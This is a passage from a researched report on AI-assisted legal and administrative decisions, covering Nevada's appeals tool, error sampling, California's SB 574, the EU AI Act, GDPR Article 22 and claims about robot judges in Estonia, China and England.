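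Claimants may not know there is a draft they could question. State senator Dina Neal complained that the department did not need claimants' consent. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argued in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that people could not opt out and might never learn that a model was involved.

The department has since begun using the tool. According to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026), nobody has reviewed how often it fails or how often referees accept its mistakes. Lawmakers have heard from people who could not reach a human during an appeal, although it is unclear whether the tool contributed to this. In August 2026 a legislative committee backed Neal's proposal for a law on transparency and bias in automated decisions, which the legislature will consider in its 2027 session.

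### Why appeals leave most errors in place

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 5 per cent are wrong. Nevada's tool could produce that rate if 10 per cent of its drafts were wrong and referees caught half of them. The errors wrong 5,000 people. If one in ten of them appeals and every appeal succeeds, the number of errors left is

100,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.10) = 4,500.

In this example, nine-tenths of the errors stand even though the appeal body makes no mistakes. To bring the number of uncorrected errors below 1,000, more than 80 per cent of the wronged people would have to appeal. Many will not, because they missed the letter, no longer have the payslips, or assume that the government's computer must be right. Those who can least afford to lose the money often have the most trouble appealing.

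Appeal figures also mislead managers. Here the agency would lose 500 appeals and could truthfully report that 99.5 per cent of its decisions stood. In Michigan, only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings stood. Neither figure measures the error rate across all decisions, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

An appeal also corrects only one person's result, while the cause of a bulk error usually affects many people. Each of the 29 tribunal decisions against Robodebt could have prompted the government to check every debt calculated by averaging income. The Royal Commission recommended that officials report important tribunal decisions to senior staff and that the tribunal publish them. Publication would also have let later recipients copy a winning argument.

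Random sampling does not depend on anyone complaining. If reviewers take 400 of the 100,000 decisions and decide them again from the original evidence, they should find about 20 errors. The standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points, so 400 reviews are enough to distinguish a 5 per cent error rate from 1 per cent, and would have revealed MiDAS's 93 per cent within days. The sample can also reveal a shared cause. If 72 per cent of the errors came from averaging, as in the second Michigan review, the agency could search its records for every averaged case and correct 3,600 of the 5,000 errors, seven times as many as the appeals did. Sampling is weaker against scattered mistakes, such as a model misreading a different fact in each transcript, because finding one does not help to locate the others.

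If better notice raised the share of wronged people who appealed from 10 to 30 per cent, appeals would correct another 1,000 decisions. The content of the notice matters as much as its delivery. Robodebt's letters mentioned a discrepancy with tax records, which the café worker could not easily interpret. A letter stating "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight" would have made the mistake obvious. The Royal Commission also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, who could find faults that individual recipients would miss.

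A pause on enforcement stops the agency from taking money while someone checks the debt, though it doesn't correct errors by itself. The Royal Commission recommended pausing recovery while a debt is under review or dispute, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. That protects only people who object. An agency introducing a new system could collect no debts until it has reviewed a first sample of them. At 4 per cent interest, waiting six months for a A$4,000 debt costs the government about A$80, plus whatever it can no longer recover from people who have spent the money or moved away.

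In Nevada, a comparable pause would mean paying benefits until a person had properly checked the ruling. This would cost the state more, because it may never recover payments to people later found ineligible. George Eldridge asked for much the same protection in 1976 and lost, partly because of that cost. But the Supreme Court also relied on the accuracy of the existing procedure, and Nevada has not yet measured the accuracy of its new procedure.

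## What the law allows in California, the European Union and public courts

California has already passed a law on AI in legal work, while Nevada's legislature will not consider its rules on automated decisions until 2027. California's Senate Bill 574 (SB 574), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers lawyers and private arbitrators and places very few requirements on judges. The European Union regulates AI that helps decide cases in both courts and arbitration. News stories about "robot judges" settling small claims in a few other countries greatly exaggerate what the courts there do.

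### What California lawyers must do

Under the signed California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a lawyer may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI, but the law does not define delegation. The same section sets conditions for lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", including telling the court about any use of generative AI in documents submitted to it. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a news item based on the governor's press release, overstates the ban when it reports that lawyers may no longer hand core work such as drafting briefs to AI, because the disclosure duty would have little purpose if lawyers could not draft with AI at all.

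The law firm Holland & Knight reads the ban more narrowly. It says AI can help with research, drafting and correspondence as long as the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgement (quoted in Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, 2026). Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) also predicts that the ban will do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool. The ban could matter more to a firm like Garfield, whose founder planned to move from checking everything to checking samples. A California lawyer who left most drafts unchecked would have trouble denying that the software was practising law.

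Lawyers must also keep clients' private information, including addresses, phone numbers and financial details, out of any AI system where people outside their control can read it. An ordinary invoice contains all of these details, so a tiler's lawyer in California could not paste the tiler's invoice into a chatbot whose provider is free to read it.

Under a stricter rule, no court filing may contain a citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified, whether it came from AI, a junior colleague or an old brief. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) traces this rule to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 appeal in which the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for quotations that ChatGPT had invented. The January draft required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, and a late amendment removed "read". Verifying that a case supports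 an argument is still hard without reading at least the relevant part. If an opponent objects, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing before the opponent can ask the court for sanctions.

This rule is written for lawyers, so it does not readily fit people who represent themselves, even when AI drafts their complaints.

### How the rules for arbitrators changed

The bill started with a much longer list of restrictions on arbitrators than the one that Newsom signed.

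| Subject | January draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating any part of the decision-making process to generative AI | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Letting AI replace the arbitrator's own analysis | Forbidden | No rule |
| Giving AI tasks that could influence a decision | Arbitrators must avoid it | No rule |
| Relying on AI-generated information from outside the record | Only after telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment | Same |
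| Sources that nobody can verify | Arbitrators must not assume that they exist | No rule |
| Responsibility for the whole award | Rests with the arbitrator, whatever AI did | No rule |

Much of the published commentary concerns the draft. Puri (2026), a former San Francisco judge, warned in *AI in ADR* that it would make the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable". Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations* also concluded that arbitrations based in California could not use the service. Both were probably right about the draft, because a proposed award can influence the real one.

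The association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), it warned that well-meant safeguards could impede innovation. Legislators then removed four clauses, including the one about influence, and the bill passed with no votes against it.

It is debatable whether this relaxed the law. The Assembly committee thought that the longer list mostly repeated the ban on delegation in different words. If so, removing the extra clauses made no difference, and the AI Arbitrator faces the same legal problem as before. But an AI summary of the exhibits can influence an arbitrator who still makes every decision, so the ban on influence was wider than a ban on delegation. A court comparing the two versions could reasonably conclude that AI may now influence an award in California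 as long as it does not decide any part of it.

### Whether an AI draft with a human signature complies

The association's rules let the AI Arbitrator make a "preliminary decision", which sounds very much like part of a decision-making process. California's law has no exception for parties who agree to let an AI make such a decision.

The association could reply that the law restricts what an arbitrator delegates, whereas here the parties gave the AI its task by accepting the rules. A court may well reject that argument, because it would let any institution avoid the ban by writing the delegation into its rules. A better reply is that an arbitrator who studies the evidence and decides independently has delegated nothing, even if the AI has already written a draft, but this holds only if the arbitrator actually did that work.

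Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, suggests a test for whether arbitrators who use AI are exercising their own judgement. They are if they review the AI's output before accepting it, have the evidence and expertise to assess it, are free to reject it, and take personal responsibility for the award. Their review is cosmetic if they only look for obvious errors, lack the time or information to do more, or face pressure from the institution to follow the AI. Evans thinks the AI Arbitrator passes this test. However, the test is meant for federal law, which on Evans's reading requires a human to make the final decision. California forbids delegating "any part" of the process, so an award could pass the test and still break the state's rule.

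Suppose the American tiler's $4,800 claim against the café owner goes to an arbitrator in California. An arbitrator who reads the messages, decides that a text counts as "written" and asks an AI to write up the reasons has used the AI only for drafting. But if the arbitrator asks the AI what "written" means and adopts its answer, the AI has decided the case. The AI Arbitrator falls between these two uses, because the arbitrator sees a proposed answer before forming a view. The arbitrator would be much safer reading the contract and messages first and noting a provisional answer.

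Taken literally, the ban could also cover harmless uses of AI, such as calculating damages. Calculating an award is arguably part of deciding it, even when the calculation is as simple as subtracting $1,500 from $4,800. Evans cites a 2025 survey in which 77 per cent of respondents thought it appropriate for arbitrators to calculate damages with AI.

The rule on outside information might help the café owner, because the parties do not see the AI Arbitrator's analysis of the issues. If that analysis counts as information "outside the record", the arbitrator must disclose it in advance and, where practical, let the parties comment. The association could object that the analysis discusses only documents already in the record. Showing the analysis to both sides would avoid this dispute.

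SB 574 sets no penalty for an arbitrator who breaks these rules. The losing party would probably have to ask a court to set the award aside because the arbitrator had exceeded their powers, and would face the same difficulty of proof as Osman and LaPaglia. Another part of the law lets California's State Bar demand records when it investigates complaints about dispute-resolution firms in a voluntary certification scheme. But read literally, that power applies only to mediations in which one party has no lawyer, so it would not cover an arbitrator's chat history.

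The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no transitional rule for arbitrations already under way, so an arbitrator who receives an AI draft in December and signs the award in January should assume that the law applies.

### Whether federal law overrides the ban

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements in contracts that involve interstate commerce, except on grounds that would invalidate any contract. It overrides state laws that conflict with it, which is called pre-emption. The Senate committee considered this risk in January and dismissed it, reasoning that the bill gives guidance on AI and does not affect whether parties can arbitrate their claims. The committee dismissed the risk too quickly, because if two builders agree to use the AI Arbitrator and California forbids it, the state has blocked the procedure in their agreement.

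Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban risks pre-emption, because the Supreme Court does not allow states to interfere with the "fundamental attributes of arbitration". That risk depends on whether a decision by software counts as arbitration. Horton's *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024) argues from the text and history of the Federal Arbitration Act that in 1925 "arbitration" meant a decision by a person. On that view, federal law does not require courts to enforce an agreement to let an AI decide, and each state may make its own rule.

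Evans reads the Act similarly. It lets courts set aside awards for "corruption", "partiality" and "misconduct", words that Evans thinks make sense only for human arbitrators. The Supreme Court has held that parties cannot add to these grounds by contract, and Evans infers that they cannot redefine "arbitrator" either. They may agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, and the agreement may bind them, but a court cannot confirm the result as an award under the Act. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards* notes that businesses have little reason to choose a robot arbitrator if courts won't enforce its decisions.

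Szalai, however, concludes in *Stranger Disputes* that the Act would govern and support AI arbitrators. The merchants who supported the Act wanted disputes settled quickly, and Szalai thinks its flexible approach to arbitration should accommodate new methods. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don’t Kill the Baby!*, also argue that the Act lets parties choose AI-driven arbitration. Evans replies that the merchants' purpose cannot change the meaning of the words Congress used to achieve it. The current Supreme Court tends to give old statutes the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed them, which favours Evans and Horton.

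Evans also argues that AI systems only simulate judgement and so cannot weigh what is reasonable or fair. This claim is much easier to dispute than the argument from the 1925 text, which does not depend on it.

If "arbitrator" in the Act means a person, the Act does not protect fully automated decisions, and California can forbid them without difficulty. But a human signs the AI Arbitrator's award, so the process counts as arbitration on either reading, and the federal duty to enforce the parties' agreement applies. The argument that the Act pre-empts SB 574 is therefore stronger for this more cautious system than for a fully automated one.

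California still has a good defense of its law in some cases. The state already requires arbitrators to disclose anything that might cast doubt on their impartiality, and a rule against secretly delegating the decision to a chatbot similarly protects what the parties agreed to. The law is most vulnerable where both sides knowingly chose an AI draft. A court could avoid the conflict by holding that an arbitrator who carefully reviews such a draft has not delegated the decision. No court has had the chance to rule on this because the law is not yet in force.

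### The case for and against a ban

Horton shows that consent may not protect people, because companies write arbitration clauses into contracts that customers and employees cannot negotiate. One study Horton cites found such clauses in the consumer contracts of 81 of the 100 largest American companies, and another estimated that similar clauses cover 60 million workers. Companies also have a new reason to automate arbitration. They typically pay the arbitrators' fees, and since 2019 lawyers have filed thousands of individual claims at once against some of them. Software would cut those fees drastically. A court might be unable to use software that gives no reasons for its decisions, but arbitrators often give none anyway.

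The argument against a ban is that many small disputes now get no decision at all, and a cheap decision might be better than none. Two businesses that understand the risks can judge for themselves whether saving time is worth a greater chance of error. A ban also prevents experiments that could show whether AI decides disputes well. Horton would rather let states adopt different rules and learn from each other's results than have a national ban or a federal duty to enforce every robot arbitration clause.

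Evans, who thinks only Congress can authorise fully automated awards, sets out what a law permitting them should contain. Parties would have to agree specifically to an AI decision, and a clause in a standard contract would not be enough. The system would have to explain its decisions, and its operators would have to test it for bias. The law would assign responsibility for errors, let courts examine how the system worked, and perhaps reserve some disputes, such as discrimination claims, for human decision-makers.

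Requiring specific consent addresses most of Horton's concern without stopping the two builders. California's law instead applies the same ban to a clause an employee never read and to a procedure two companies chose after taking advice. A better rule would forbid AI decisions under standard-form contracts and allow them when both sides agree after the dispute has arisen, as many users of the AI Arbitrator would.

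### Judges in California

An earlier version of SB 574 also required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone helping them, had relied on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling. In July legislators agreed to replace this requirement with a review, every two years, of the court system's AI standard. The signed law requires a review but sets no interval. Under the existing standard, judges should consider whether to disclose AI use in material they give to the public.

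Lawyers must therefore tell the court when they use AI in a brief, but judges need not tell the parties when they use it in a judgment. This difference matters because judges have started using AI. The Assembly committee describes a pilot in Los Angeles County of an AI clerk from the company Learned Hand. The clerk combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the committee reports active pilots in at least nine other states. Such tools help judges research, analyze and draft, but the judges still issue the rulings. Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State’s Generative AI Use* (2025) describes a separate rule on AI policies for California's trial and appeal courts.

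American law sometimes requires disclosure. Evans cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a software estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court required that the judge make the final decision and that the report carry written warnings about the software's limits. The case concerned criminal sentencing, so it does not bind arbitrators or determine what a civil judge must disclose, but a similar warning would suit an AI-drafted judgment.

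### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also includes systems used similarly in arbitration and other alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects. This provision would cover a European version of the AI Arbitrator, but not a service like Garfield, which works for one party.

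High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. According to the University of Oxford's *Estonia* (2026), these cover risk assessment, training data, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. People must also be told that an AI system is helping with their case and what role it plays.

Article 14 of the Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override or stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This is a modest requirement, because the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions might well have known about automation bias, and the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

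The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that investigators can trace what happened. Developers and users must normally keep those logs for at least six months. That may be too short for litigation, since eight months passed between the award and its annulment in the Quebec case. A losing party would therefore need to ask for the logs to be kept as soon as a challenge looked likely. The duty to keep logs does not by itself entitle the parties to see them. A separate article gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

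Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are outside the high-risk category. Article 6 also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, or prepare for an assessment, provided they do not materially influence the decision. The developer first assesses whether its system is exempt and must document that assessment.

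In a multi-agent system, an agent that only sorts the exhibits by date probably qualifies for the exemption. But if the decider relies on another agent's summary of the file instead of the documents, that summary has materially influenced the outcome, especially if it leaves out the tiler's text message. The developer should then treat the whole system as high-risk, rather than describe the summarising agent as preparatory and only the drafting agent as high-risk.

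These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were not ready. For this category, they would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest. The delay would give arbitration bodies up to 16 more months to prepare, but the people whose cases they decide would go without the Act's protection during that time.

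### Automated decisions and explanations

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The rule protects people, not companies, so it covers a tiler who trades alone but not a building firm.

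Article 22 covers decisions that are "solely" automated, but an automated system can fall under it even when a human signs the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice established this in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to accept or refuse applicants. It argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

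By analogy, an AI draft could count as the decision if arbitrators nearly always sign it unchanged. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lenders were separate businesses and an arbitrator must give reasons. Even so, how arbitrators use the draft may matter more than who signs it. A service that wants to stay outside Article 22 should be able to show that its arbitrators really examine the evidence.

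In February 2025 the same court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the credit agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much the customer could see.

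The court also suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, which is close to running a metamorphic test for one person. The tiler's customer might be told, "A letter on day 12 would have reduced the award to £3,300, but your text message did not." The customer would then know which reading of "written" to challenge. An explanation that covered only the deadline would be equally true but would leave out the ruling that mattered, so the choice of comparison also needs checking.

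### Estonia's robot judge

In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was planning an AI judge for small claims. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* repeated the story that the justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000, whose decisions could be appealed to a human. It described the project as in its infancy.

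In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (February 2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and said that no such project, "or even an ambition", existed in the Estonian public sector. Horton's 2024 article still lists Estonia as having announced that it would delegate some small complaints to an algorithm, citing *Wired*.

Estonia has a partly automated procedure for payment orders, which dates from 2006. A creditor applies online for a sum of up to €8,000, and a department of the Pärnu County Court handles the claim. Software prepares and issues the order from information the parties supply, and the order is enforceable like a judgment. People still check matters such as jurisdiction and whether the debtor has received the papers. In 2022 the ministry said that this department handled about half of all civil cases.

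This is much closer to an English default judgment than to a trial, and a debtor who does not reply runs the same risk. If the debtor objects, the dispute needs ordinary proceedings, so the software never has to interpret a word like "written". According to the University of Oxford, the official description does not expressly tell parties that the initial decision is semi-automated.

Estonia may go further than its current system for payment orders. Its court plan for 2024 to 2030 includes AI that would analyse evidence and draft decisions in standard cases, with judges keeping final responsibility. In 2020 the chief justice, Villu Kõve, did not rule out AI handling some standard matters from beginning to end, with people involved only in disputes and appeals.

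### China's assistant judges and an English proposal

Horton opens with another robot judge, Xiaozhi. In 2019, it reportedly questioned the parties to a lending dispute in Hangzhou, China, analysed their evidence and issued a ruling in half an hour. Chinese courts were testing such systems as part of a very expensive "smart courts" programme, but one quick hearing does not show that software had the power to decide cases.

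In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion stating that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference and remain formally responsible for the judgment, as arbitrators do under California's rule. But the opinion cannot ensure that a busy judge checks an AI-written draft properly.

In a 2023 speech, Geoffrey Vos, England's most senior civil judge, suggested that machines might eventually decide some very minor cases. Parties would have to know which decisions a machine had made, and could always appeal to a human judge. English courts have not adopted the idea. Data protection law may be less of an obstacle than in the EU, because Parliament relaxed the British version of Article 22 in 2025. The relaxed version generally permits automated decisions that do not use especially sensitive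 data, if people can have a human intervene and can contest the result.

None of these three countries appears to let a language model decide a contested small claim on its own in 2026. If one did, the details of the right to a human judge would be very important, because the loser usually has to identify an error in order to appeal, within a deadline and perhaps for a fee. A person who cannot tell that "written" has two meanings will not know there is anything to appeal.

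A better design, modelled on payment orders, would make the machine's decision a proposal that lapses if either party objects in time. The tiler's customer could reject an award of £4,800 without explaining what was wrong with it, and a judge would then hear the case from the start. Many people would object simply because they had lost, so the court would save less time. The court would still need to make sure that the customer had received the proposal and understood that they would have to pay if they did not object.
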